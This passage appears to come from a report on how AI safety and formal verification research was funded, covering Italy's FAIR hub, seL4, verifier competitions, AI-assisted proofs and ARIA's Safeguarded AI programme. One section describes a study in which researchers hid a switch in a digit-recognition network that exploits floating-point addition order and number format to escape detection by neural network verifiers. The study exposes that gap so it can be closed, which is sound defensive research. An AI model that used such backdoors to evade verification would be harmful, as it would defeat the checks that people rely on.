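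No session had safety or verification as its theme, though several talks dealt with related problems. Elisa Ricci of the University of Trento spoke about unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model) and about preventing leaks of private information. Two researchers from Bologna discussed how to speed up official checks on AI products during supervised trials. Bruno Lepri of Fondazione Bruno Kessler talked about designing AI agents that stay under human control when working in groups.

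Aniello Murano's talk, on module checking, was the closest to formal verification. Module checking tests whether a system meets a formal specification however its surroundings behave, such as whether a lift never moves with its doors open, whichever buttons the passengers press. Murano's subject is theoretical, as were many of the nine talks in the two machine learning sessions. FAIR's teams evidently still did theory, although the ministry had rewarded progress towards working technology in its scoring grid.

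The programme is weak evidence of how much safety research FAIR paid for, because organisers choose talks partly for variety and public interest, and a team could have published a good safety paper without getting a slot. It is better evidence of what FAIR wanted to be known for, since whole sessions covered health, energy efficiency and explainable AI.

FAIR also gave €11.8 million to 26 companies, or about €450,000 each, according to I3P's *Six AI projects supported by the FAIR Acceleration Program 2025 presented their* (2025). I3P, the start-up incubator of Politecnico di Torino, also helped six teams of FAIR researchers pitch their ideas to investors. The companies' projects included a hotel-booking assistant, a tool for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs and a hat for people with impaired vision. One firm's framework for developing explainable AI is probably the closest of these projects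 to safety research.

The €11.8 million is about a quarter of the €45.4 million that FAIR planned to pass on through cascade calls. Some of the rest probably went to academic groups, since researchers from six universities outside the partnership gave talks in Rome. Modest products are a reasonable result for companies that had less than two years, but they don't show whether the same money could have bought progress on a harder problem.

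### A proof about the wrong network

Hungary used its recovery plan to fund an Artificial Intelligence National Laboratory, which helped pay for *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). In it, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue that none of the leading programs they know of for verifying neural networks can guarantee that a network is safe in actual use.

Verifiers treat a network as a mathematical function whose numbers can have unlimited digits. A real computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of every operation. Szász and colleagues call the exact function the theoretical network and the program that people run the deployed network. Good verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the exact answer always lies between the two. But the deployed network may not output the exact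 answer.

The problem comes from the order in which a computer adds numbers. Suppose a computer that keeps only three significant digits has to add twenty 1s and 1,000, then subtract 1,000. The exact answer is 20.

| Order | What the computer does | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The 1s first | The 1s add up to 20. Adding 1,000 gives 1,020, which has three significant digits, so no rounding is needed. Subtracting 1,000 leaves 20. | 20 |
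| The 1,000 first | 1,000 + 1 is 1,001, which rounds back to 1,000. The same happens with each of the other 1s. Subtracting 1,000 leaves 0. | 0 |

A verifier that adds the 1s first never rounds, so its lower and upper bounds are both 20, which is the exact answer. But if the deployed network starts with the 1,000, it outputs 0, which is outside the proven bounds.

Real computers keep far more digits, but the same thing happens with larger numbers. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 makes no difference once a number reaches 2⁵³, or about 9 quadrillion. In the 32-bit format, this happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many inputs the network processes at once. Chips that do many calculations in parallel may also change the order from one run to the next.

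Using more digits in the verifier doesn't help, because it only describes the theoretical network more precisely. A verifier could instead look for the order of addition that gives the lowest output and calculate its lower bound in that order. Szász and colleagues prove this would work, but they also prove that simple rules for finding the order, such as adding the largest numbers first, sometimes fail. They suspect that no efficient method exists for the general case.

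To show that an attacker could exploit the problem, they hid a switch in a published network that recognises handwritten digits. The switch is a small unit that calculates a sum like the one above, and its result depends only on the computer, not on the images. If the result is what the attacker expects, the network reads 98.11% of the digits correctly. Otherwise, its answers change and its accuracy falls to 0.11%.

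Three versions of the switch react to the order of addition, and two others react to the number format, one to 32-bit and one to 64-bit. Szász and colleagues ran the first three in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two types of chip and two batch sizes. They then tested whether eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, could detect the switches. A configuration passed if it certified none of the first 100 test images.

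| What triggers the switch | Where it was triggered | Verifier configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder to detect | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | 0 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Number format | In the format it was built to detect | 0 of 10 |

With one combination of library and graphics chip, the easiest switch made the network fail when it processed images one at a time, but not in batches of ten. An engineer who tested only in batches of ten would have missed the failure.

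The hardest switch never activated, so its threat is still theoretical. The number-format switches are more worrying because they worked as intended and no verifier caught them. An attacker would still have to supply the network and know something about the computer that will run it. In an ordinary network, rounding differences are usually tiny, although Szász and colleagues cite a study in which changing only the order of operations produced wrong answers.

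They don't offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they point out that existing methods would work if the deployed network always used the same order, format and rounding, and the verifier copied all three. That might be realistic for a chip in a car's braking system, where engineers control the hardware, but it would be much harder for a large model running on thousands of parallel processors.

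### Why this paper suited short funding

The Szeged paper is good evidence that recovery-plan money can pay for more than incremental work. It questions what the whole field has been proving, and three people at one university wrote it. But the subject also suited a short grant. A team needs only one convincing counterexample to refute the claim that a verifier's guarantee holds in practice, and it can test that counterexample on a small network with other people's tools. Building a verifier that covers every possible order of addition could take much longer and might fail completely.

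The team also built on earlier work, planting the switches with a method that Zombori and colleagues had published in 2021, before the recovery-plan grant. Two theory projects in Britain's Alignment Project similarly started from existing tools. Another group described a similar gap between verified and deployed networks at about the same time as the team did.

The recovery plan deserves only part of the credit for the paper, whose acknowledgements also list a second Hungarian grant and a project with the car-technology company Continental that supports student research. One impressive paper also doesn't show how often this kind of funding leads to bold work. FAIR may have paid for papers just as original.

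### What happened to the researchers

At its launch, FAIR planned to hire 100 doctoral students and 150 fixed-term researchers, according to the National Research Council (CNR). These posts were a small part of the hiring by Italy's partnerships, national research centres and regional innovation networks, which Perani estimates had taken on 12,409 people by May 2025.

Many of those jobs were due to end at about the same time. *Un piano straordinario per spese ordinarie* (Fuggetta, 2026) cites a count by the doctoral researchers' association ADI of more than 35,000 temporary university contracts that expired or will expire in 2025 and 2026. Alfonso Fuggetta ran Cefriel, a digital innovation centre linked to Politecnico di Milano, for many years. He collected his data with the help of AI tools and asks readers to report mistakes, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

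The total overstates the problem because it includes doctoral students, who would have had to move on anyway, and covers the whole university system, not just jobs the recovery plan paid for. Fuggetta's figures for "type A" researchers, who have fixed-term junior posts, are more useful. Their number peaked at nearly 9,500 and has since fallen below 7,000.

The ministry has two schemes to keep some of these people. One provides €50 million over two years for about 1,600 type A researchers whose contracts are ending, roughly a quarter of those still in post. The other provides €60 million a year from 2027 to give permanent jobs to as many as 2,000 researchers, about 1,000 of them from recovery-plan projects. For 2,000 researchers, that is €30,000 each a year, probably less than a researcher costs, so universities would have to pay the rest.

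Universities may struggle to keep the researchers they hired with recovery-plan money. Cignarella and Turati expect universities' main government grant to be 5.5% lower in real terms in 2026–27 than in 2022. They also ask whether universities will meet a requirement to keep at least two of every five of these fixed-term researchers. For FAIR, that would mean keeping at least 60 of the planned 150.

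The recovery plan was supposed to open another route through companies, with doctoral scholarships that firms would help pay for. In the first year, students took up only 1,708 of the 5,000 available, and the government later cut its overall target from 15,000 scholarships to 6,000. ADI argues that most Italian companies are small and have little use for advanced research skills. People who can verify neural networks may do better than most, but many of the jobs for them are probably abroad.

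When researchers leave after three years on a proof, they take with them knowledge of which approaches failed and why, which often nobody has written down. The American study of funding gaps found lasting harm to students and postdocs even when their laboratory eventually got its money, and FAIR's staff had no renewal to wait for. Italy could have reduced the damage by staggering the contracts, but the EU's closing date gave every partnership a reason to finish at about the same time.

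### Do the hubs have a future?

A project page from the KDD research laboratory in Pisa listed "ensuring the long-term sustainability of the FAIR Hub" as one of six aims. But the hub had running costs that the research grant couldn't cover. For 2025 it asked its members and other participants for €460,000, according to Sapienza's *Contributo al Fondo di Gestione Fondazione FAIR* (2025). Members taking part in the research paid €20,000 each. The total was about 1.2% of FAIR's average yearly grant, but this expense is much harder to justify once the grant ends.

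Fuggetta (2026) argues in *Le strutture nate con il PNRR cercano una exit strategy* that most hubs add too little to deserve permanent funding. Their main job was to pass the ministry's money to universities and companies and account for the spending. Agritech, the national centre for agricultural technology, describes itself in its accounts as a "pass through" vehicle. The hubs have no permanent researchers of their own, so they can't easily compete for ordinary grants. Fuggetta would ask each hub what it could produce that wouldn't exist without it. If the answer is vague, universities could keep working together under simple agreements, without paying for an office, a board and auditors.

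He has a good case, but he also has an interest in it, since Cefriel has no permanent public subsidy and earns its income from contracts, training and competitive grants. His financial examples also come from Agritech and the supercomputing centre, not FAIR. He accepts that some hubs have built shared datasets, equipment and networks that would be expensive to replace. For those, he suggests stable public funding with regular independent reviews, as Germany's Fraunhofer institutes have. Perani likewise sees the skills of the people hired as a valuable asset, provided they find productive work.

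This defence is stronger for people and networks than for the hubs themselves. A logician in Naples who met a safety engineer through FAIR can phone her next year whether or not the foundation still exists. But somebody has to maintain a shared dataset or set of tests. In AI safety, a library of checked proofs can become useless within a few years if nobody updates it to work with new software. A small permanent team could be worth its cost if it did this maintenance, but passing on grants doesn't require one.

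The government has set aside €300 million for 2027 and 2028. If the 14 partnerships and five national centres shared it equally, each would get about €7.9 million a year, a fifth of what FAIR had before. The real share will be lower, because some health projects are also eligible. Fuggetta objects that only organisations with recovery-plan funding can get this money, so a new group with a better idea can't compete. The new funding also starts at least eight months after the partnerships' final deadline, by which time many temporary staff may have left.

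Some money may arrive sooner. In February 2026 Italy's Ministry of University and Research approved 27 projects under another national programme, and FAIR is in two of them.

| Project | FAIR's role | Partner | Rank of 27 | Total cost | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINTESI | Leader | SERICS, the cybersecurity partnership | 5th | €20.0 million | €13.9 million |
| AI4Nature | Partner | National Biodiversity Future Center | 18th | €20.0 million | €14.2 million |

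If FAIR received half the support for each project, it would get about €14 million, an eighth of its original grant. The ministry will cover about 92% of SINTESI's research costs but only half the cost of a second part, which seems to be about innovation and links with business. The partners must find the remaining €6.1 million of SINTESI's budget.

FAIR's success is some evidence that its hub can do more than distribute money. But all the leaders on the list appear to be recovery-plan hubs, so a university with a similar idea may not have been able to apply on its own.

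The new projects could also change what FAIR's researchers study. Cybersecurity is closely related to several problems in AI safety, and the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed saw some of the largest gaps there. Biodiversity is much less related. A team that developed a way to check AI agents under FAIR might now have to apply it to wildlife monitoring to keep its staff. That could be a useful test of the method, but the team would be choosing its next problem based on what funding was available.

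### What outsiders can find out

There is little public information for judging these programmes. In its 2026 audit of ten countries, the European Court of Auditors found that countries publish too little about the results of their recovery plans. National websites generally show which milestones a country has reached, but not what the projects achieved. The audit didn't cover Italy or Hungary, but Perani reaches a similar conclusion about Italy and says that the EU's minimum requirements shouldn't limit what the country publishes.

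The EU also requires each country to name the 100 largest recipients of its recovery money. None of the ten countries named more than 100, and public bodies received more than 80% of the money on these lists. For research, such a list might name a ministry or a large university without showing which group did the work. Bulgaria publishes much more, on a website where anyone can look up an organisation's projects, contracts and payments. A reader could use it to find out whether a verification group had been paid and had met its targets, but not whether its proofs were any good.

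Official targets don't help much either. Cignarella and Turati ask how the partnerships' achievements can be measured when many targets count only completed projects. Italy's regional innovation networks, for example, had a target of ten completed networks by 2026. By that standard, a partnership that solved a major problem in AI safety would count the same as one that completed its project without producing useful results.

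Perani wants the programmes to report their papers and patents. AI safety would also benefit from a record of failed approaches and of where the temporary staff went next. Without the staff record, nobody can tell whether Italy lost its newly trained researchers or they moved to other useful jobs.

Researchers could do part of this work themselves. The Szeged paper gives its recovery-plan grant number, so they could collect other papers with the same number and compare their novelty with that of papers funded by ordinary Hungarian grants. Papers that list several grants would make the comparison less clear. Working out which funding gave better value would also be hard, because the European Commission doesn't collect the actual cost of each measure in a recovery plan, even when national governments have the figures.

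## How large formal verification projects were funded

FAIR had three years because the EU facility was closing. Some of the best-known formal verification projects took longer, under several kinds of funder. One project's team published a detailed account of how it spent its time.

### Twenty person-years for one kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, a deliberately small version of the part of an operating system that controls the hardware. A bug there can damage anything else on the machine. Between April 2005 and July 2009, a group in Sydney proved that seL4's C code does only what a written specification allows. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, explain that they first proved that a detailed design met the specification, and then that the C code met the design.

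| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the formal specification and design models | 0.5 |
| Proving that the design meets the specification | 8 |
| Proving that the C code meets the design | 3 |

About 80% of the work on the design proof went into invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, once a program deletes an object in memory, no other program may still hold a permission that points to it. Every operation must preserve every invariant, so adding a small feature can force the team to redo many old proofs.

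The 22.7 person-years average just over five people at a time. NICTA, the group's employer, gave a similar figure of six people over five years, quoted in a post on the Secure Coding mailing list. The Australian government and the Australian Research Council funded NICTA, which was a national research institute for information technology. Klein and colleagues put the cost at $362 per line of code, or about $3.1 million for 8,700 lines. Without adjusting for inflation, that is less than SAFEXPLAIN's budget. seL4 was unusual because half a dozen people could work on one proof for more than four years.

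On an ordinary three-year grant, the group would have had to apply for its next grant around month 27, in July 2007. Reviewers could have checked a proof about an early version of the design, but nothing yet about the C program. Most of the proof about the C code came after November 2007.

The work also became more valuable after 2009, and a funder that had stopped paying when the first proof was finished would have missed two later security proofs. Once the group had proved the C code correct, it could prove security properties of the much simpler specification, and they would also hold for the code. Proving that programs can't change data without permission took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of the group's estimate for proving it directly from the code. Proving that programs can't leak information to each other took another 41 person-months and ended in November 2012.

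### CSIRO withdraws its support

In 2015 NICTA became part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In May 2021 CSIRO told the seL4 group, by then called Trustworthy Systems, that it would move staff to AI projects or let them go. A spokesperson called formal methods "a mature area of technology" with enough support elsewhere, according to iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*.

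CSIRO had some reason to think so. Defence and aerospace organisations were already using seL4, and the developers had set up an independent foundation in 2020 to look after it. A research agency can't fund every successful tool forever. But the finished kernel was only part of the group's work. Gernot Heiser, the group's founder, listed several unsolved problems in *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021), a post on his microkerneldude blog, including guaranteeing that urgent tasks finish on time, stopping programs from leaking secrets through the timing of their actions, and verifying seL4 when it runs on several processors at once.

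Heiser (microkerneldude, 2021) quotes CSIRO's chief executive telling a Senate committee that the seL4 breakthrough dated from the early 2000s. That date can't be right for the proof, which the group finished in 2009. According to InnovationAus' *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*, the chief executive also pointed out that the technology earned no continuing royalties. Royalties are a poor test of public research, since much of the benefit of a secure kernel goes to people who never pay for it.

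The group had been shrinking before the announcement, from more than 50 people to fewer than 20 in two years, according to Trustworthy Systems. Outside grants didn't protect it, because an institution that no longer wants a project can return the grant. CSIRO returned money the US Air Force had given for the work on timing leaks, although Heiser said that work was going well.

The University of New South Wales, where Heiser was a professor, took the group back and gave it six months of bridging support. By late July the group had used an Australian Research Council grant to prove another security property for a version of seL4 on a different type of processor. The German company HENSOLDT Cyber had paid for an earlier part of that work. Contracts with a Swiss company and a research centre in the United Arab Emirates followed. The leaders of the verification work also founded a company, Proofcraft,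 which was sponsoring the 2026 seL4 conference, according to Brecknell's *Thank you Proofcraft, silver sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2026*.

seL4 survived on a mixture of grants, contracts and university money, but by then it had a finished proof and paying users. A group that lost its institute in 2007, halfway through the proof, would have had much less to offer a company.

### A small team and a consortium

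CompCert, a compiler from the French public research institute Inria, needed far less work. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and CompCert comes with a proof that the translation doesn't change what the program does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about three person-years and 42,000 lines for the Rocq proof checker. By the earlier estimate, one researcher on a three-year grant has about 26 months for research, so two people could have done this work within one grant. Inria also employs permanent researchers, who can spend years thinking about a problem before the work counted in such estimates begins.

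Verisoft is a better test of whether consortia suit long problems. This German consortium, with money from the federal research ministry, set out to verify a complete system, including the processor, compiler, kernel and the programs running on top, which was a broader goal than seL4's. Its partners reported about 245,000 proof steps, and theirs was the only proof Trustworthy Systems knew of that was larger than its own proof of seL4.

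Klein and colleagues say that Verisoft didn't complete every proof but did show that people could verify a whole stack like this. However, its simplified kernel ran about a hundred times slower than a practical one. Verisoft shows that a consortium with many partners can attempt something very ambitious. The problem may have suited a consortium unusually well, because each layer of a computer system has a specification that the next layer relies on. Once two groups agree on a specification, they can work separately, which avoids some of the coordination problems that Cummings and Kiesler found.

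A successor project, Verisoft XT, tried to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's commercial software for running several operating systems on one machine. It abandoned that proof and instead demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealised version. The team may have chosen a problem it could finish by a deadline, or it may have responded sensibly to a target that was too hard for the tools of the time. The project still made progress on verifying programs that run on several processors at once.

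### Phases and attackers

HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, used formal methods to protect vehicles such as drones from hackers. It ran in phases and paid teams to attack the resulting systems. Manso's model suggests why this could work well, since researchers trying something new need to find out when it has failed. If an attacker takes over a drone, both the researchers and the funder can quickly see that the protection has failed.

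The seL4 group and its partners put the seL4 kernel on a HACMS research drone. In August 2021, three months after CSIRO's announcement, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the drone, and they failed, according to Trustworthy Systems. A few days at a conference is a limited test, and the account comes from the defenders. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a programme director at the British funding agency ARIA also credits HACMS with proving that verified software can be made meaningfully secure. He isn't neutral, since the former head of HACMS was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

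HACMS is good evidence that fixed phases can work for verification, but its drone team could start from seL4, a kernel that another funder had spent years paying for. Fixed phases suited the work of applying an existing proof. They might have worked less well for the first two years of the seL4 project, when the group mostly built tools and there was no system to attack.

### The projects that nobody describes

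These histories are biased towards successful projects. Klein and colleagues had good reason to count their hours, because they had a famous result to explain. Most of the criticisms of Verisoft above also come from them, although they led a competing project.

Their survey of earlier work mentions several attempts that ended differently. In the late 1970s, a team at UCLA spent five person-years trying to verify a secure version of Unix. It finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs about the code. Another project of that period, the Provably Secure Operating System, never completed any substantial proofs about its code. Other such projects probably never published a paper.

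NICTA's success is risky evidence that long-term institutional support produces breakthroughs. If ten institutes had each supported a group for five years and only NICTA's had succeeded, the surviving record might look much the same. The total effort behind one verified kernel would then be closer to 200 person-years than 20.

### What neural network verifiers can prove

Neural network verification has a better public record, because its researchers have held a yearly competition since 2020. Each test consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns points for proving the property or finding an input that violates it, and loses 15 times as many for a wrong answer.

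Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that seven teams competed that year on ten scored sets of tests. By 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 scored sets. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won in both years. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it solved 3,164 of 3,373 tests, or 94%, in the main part of the 2026 competition. It proved the property in 1,982 of the solved tests and found a counterexample in the rest.

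That is impressive, but many of the tests are easy. A simple tool that Kaulen wrote as a baseline solved 46% of the tests. Almost a third of the tests come from one set that uses networks with only about 4,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

That set is interesting for AI safety because it deals with chatbots. One of its networks has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers took many such questions, generated different wordings of each, and used a language model to turn every sentence into a list of numbers. For each question, they drew the smallest box around the numbers for all its wordings. The tool then has to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers infinitely many points, but a user's wording might fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced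 the numbers, or the chatbot's reply.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. Tools must determine whether small changes, to one pixel or to all 150,528 values in the image, can change its answer. The networks with newer designs are much smaller. The two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as large language models, have about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that tools had a chance of verifying them, and these networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

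A set of image classifiers gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost for the sake of verification. One network, trained to be easier to verify, labels 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66% of the test pictures, α,β-CROWN can prove that the label stays correct if every pixel value changes by up to 2/255. Even with 1,000 seconds for each picture, it ran out of time on 6.6% of them.

The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers want each tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. They tightened the rules on rounding in 2026, but the competition can't eliminate the differences between theoretical and deployed networks that the Szeged group exploited.

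### Overlapping grants, with the same people

The acknowledgements in the 2026 report list ten research awards: three from the US Air Force's research office, five from NSF, one from DARPA and one from Germany's main research funder, the DFG. The Air Force and DARPA award numbers contain the years 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2023. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing.

This funding looks much more like the chain of ordinary grants that Ricón recommends than like seL4's years inside one institute. No single award paid for the tools, and a new one seems to have followed whenever one ended. But the list of awards is probably incomplete, because none of the nine people who wrote the report were on the winning team.

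The teams also provide some continuity. Five of the seven tools from 2023 returned in 2026, each with at least one of the same people. At Stony Brook University, Stanley Bak supervised one student on a tool called nnenum in 2023 and worked with two different people on it in 2026. A professor with a permanent post can keep a tool going as students change, as long as a grant is available to pay them.

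Progress in this field is also easy to see. A team can add one technique, enter the competition in July and show a reviewer how many more tests it solves, so short grants suit this work well. A team trying to work out what a chatbot should never do would have no such score to report. Researchers on short grants might neglect properties that aren't in the competition, though in 2026 the organisers introduced a new language for writing more complex specifications.

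### Proofs in weeks

Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, took two months to build. Bak and Doug Wehbe made it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 tests, compared with 1,378 for nnenum, which Bak and Wehbe also entered. This suggests that catching up with a leading tool no longer takes years, although Vibecheck still relies on published methods that took other groups years of research.

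AI has reduced the cost of machine-checked proofs even more. The best-measured example is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). The two MIT researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. They went from an idea to a finished theorem in 102 days and spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, though their own time would have cost far more.

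Ebner (2026) worked even faster in *SafeJIT*. His agents wrote a small JavaScript engine and a proof that no input can crash it. The engine translates programs into machine code while they run, which is a common source of security holes in web browsers.

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 | SafeJIT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 | 6,657 | About 6,500 |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million | 485,000 |
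| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 | 75 |
| Human effort | 20.5 person-years | Two researchers, 102 days | One researcher, four weeks |

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the old rule of thumb as half a person-day of proof, or about four hours, for each line of seL4. The two MIT researchers spent at most about 15 minutes per line, assuming both worked all 102 days. That is roughly a sixteenth of the seL4 figure, or about a ninth if the seL4 figure excludes the nine person-years that group spent on tools.

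The two kernels are not equally hard to verify, and the theorems proved about them differ. The xv6 proof covers several processors running at once, as well as the boot code, which the original seL4 proof left out. The seL4 group later proved that one program can't spy on another, which the xv6 proof doesn't show. Both 2026 projects relied on separation logic, a method for reasoning about programs, and on an official description of the processor that other people had spent years developing. Ebner also reused parts of the MIT work.

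*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project closer to Verisoft's. In five weeks, one researcher directed agents to build and verify a chain from application code to a processor design ready for manufacture. Microsoft engineers report something similar for SymCrypt, the company's cryptography library. Slides from Lean (2026), named after the proof checker, quote one of them as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

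These accounts have the same bias as the older histories, since a researcher whose agents made no progress for three months is less likely to publish. But xv6 and SafeJIT are enough to show that seL4's 20 person-years, and the group's estimate of six to repeat the job for a new kernel, are no longer good guides to the effort needed to verify a program of this size. Those figures are therefore a weak argument for a ten-year grant.

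Maintenance now takes less labor too. The seL4 group changed less than 5% of its code to add a faster way for programs to reply to messages, but repairing the proofs took about a person-year. After each change to xv6, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. Most of the xv6 changes were probably simpler than the seL4 change, but this kind of repair no longer needs a large permanent staff.

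### Deciding what to prove

Writing the models of seL4 took only half a person-year, but that figure understates the work of specification, because trying to prove the design correct then led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification. Roughly half of the changes at that stage fixed real errors, and the rest made the proof easier. The seL4 team was also specifying a type of program that engineers had understood for decades.

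Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing specifications took the most time. When an agent couldn't prove a theorem, they often had to strengthen a specification, update everything that depended on it and try again, and each attempt took about an hour. Several times, agents repeated themselves for days without making progress, and the researchers discarded the work and restarted with a more precise goal. Three parts of the kernel needed three attempts each. The researchers later concluded that they "did not fully understand the problem" they had set. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

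Near the end, the researchers also discovered that one of their theorems was empty. It was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk every time. The proof checker had accepted it because the proof was valid. An agent had recorded the flaw in a long design document, which they hadn't read in full.

Ebner's theorem has a different limit. It rules out crashes, but the engine could still get a sum wrong. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company Succinct recommends that people write by hand the definitions a proof depends on and leave only the proofs to the model. Succinct found that mistakes in those definitions could weaken a theorem without making it false.

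Even so, AI also helps with specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes gave an agent a rough specification that they expected to fail, because the failed proof showed them which cases they had missed. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports a system that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set drawn from seL4, where people had already written the statements. The researcher with a notebook of definitions of deception could use such tools to test each definition in an afternoon instead of a month, and might get through the notebook within one short grant. If a definition survived, she would still have to judge whether it covered what people mean by deception, because a proof checker can't determine that.

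## Safeguarded AI: a British programme that changed course midway

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Britain's Parliament created to fund technological breakthroughs, is backing a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. In autumn 2025 ARIA cancelled its largest award, worth £18 million, because it expected general AI models to acquire the abilities that the winner would have spent two years building. AI agents had not yet verified a whole kernel, but ARIA expected that they soon would.

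Most of ARIA's documents about the programme share the title *Safeguarded AI*, so their dates are the easiest way to tell them apart.

### A proof before the AI acts

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, proposed the original plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that ordinary safety tests give too little assurance. An evaluation covers a finite list of questions, and a model that passes may still misbehave when a user asks something nobody tested. He wanted guarantees that cover every situation within a stated range.

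He proposed a "gatekeeper" that checks a proof that an action is safe before letting an AI system take it. People and AI assistants first build a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. They then write a safety specification, which sets a limit on the probability of a given harm. The AI has to supply a proof certificate, evidence that may be hard to find but that a simple program can check.

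Suppose an AI system controls the frequency of an electricity grid. Each second it removes half of the error in the frequency, and disturbances add at most 1 unit. If the error is 2 or less, it will be at most 2/2 + 1 = 2 a second later, and the same reasoning applies to every second after that. The number 2 is a certificate that the error will never exceed 2, and anyone can check it with that one line of arithmetic. A claim that the error never exceeds 1.5 would fail the check, because 1.5/2 + 1 is 1.75.

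The proof's guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If a storm adds 3 units at once, the error can reach 4, even though the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple therefore also planned software to spot data that doesn't fit the model, and a more cautious backup controller to take over when verification fails.

Specifications are also difficult to choose, because one can rule out a controller that prevents far more harm than it causes. Dalrymple's example limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Suppose a similar specification allows at most 1 new blackout in 10,000 days, and a world model contains 10,000 equally likely days. Blackouts occur on 50 of those days without the controller and on 12 with it, 10 of which would have happened anyway. The controller fails the specification because it causes 2 blackouts,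 even though it prevents 40. The programme also pays social scientists to study how the people affected could choose such a limit.

### Where the money was going

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each addressing a common doubt about the idea. The amounts in the table come from two listings of funding opportunities, Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and from ARIA's April 2025 call, *Safeguarded AI*.

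| Technical area | The doubt | Original funding plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory and £14.2 million for software |
| Machine learning | An AI system that provably meets a specification would cost too much to compete | £1 million to prepare bids, then one award of £18 million |
| Applications | Nobody would use such a system, because ordinary AI would be good enough | Small early projects, then two to four full teams |

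ARIA had expected to make 10 to 16 awards for theory, but its June 2026 project list, *Safeguarded AI*, has 22 theory projects. Many are in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics that the programme uses to combine different kinds of model. Independent researchers lead two of the projects. Dalrymple expected the theorists to change problems every few months if it made sense, and planned to judge them largely by how much they built on each other's work. That is unusually flexible for a public grant, though the programme still had a fixed end.

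At ARIA, an expert programme director chooses the projects and can redirect or stop them while they run. Outside reviewers advise the director, who has to justify the choices internally. ARIA expects good proposals to be outstanding on some criteria and weaker on others, and considers how they fit together as a portfolio. A bold proposal that divides reviewers can therefore win if the director believes in it. The director has something like a golden ticket for every award, with the same drawback that the choice depends heavily on one person's taste.

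### The award that nobody won

The £18 million award was almost a third of the programme's budget. The winner was to adapt leading AI models to build world models, reason consistently about them, verify safety, and train controllers that could pass verification.

In April 2025, ARIA offered to fund up to five teams for 3.5 months of preparation, with one or two people working full time on each team. It warned them that it might fund nobody in the end. In June it opened the main competition to everyone, including teams without a preparatory grant.

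The June call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), asked for applications of 30 to 50 pages by 1 October. Applicants could use at most 10 pages for the technical questions but up to 40 for questions about the organisation. The host had to be a non-profit in Britain with excellent cybersecurity and a board committed to the public interest. Companies and universities could set up such a non-profit but couldn't run the research themselves. ARIA feared the technology would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Applicants also needed pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders, conditional on the applicant winning.

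The call included one question worth copying, in which ARIA asked applicants to choose measures of progress, test existing tools on them, and predict how the scores would change over two years, taking general AI progress into account. Suppose a team expects its system to improve from 20% to 80% on some measure, but thinks ordinary models will reach 70% without its help. Only 10 points of the improvement would then be due to the grant.

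By autumn Dalrymple had reached a similar conclusion about the whole award. In a November 2025 interview, he told ARIA that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had shown the same thing for four or five models in a row. He now thought many of the abilities he needed would soon arrive without a dedicated team.

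Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that the competition would probably end without a winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised that he could. They called the chief executive, who agreed.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

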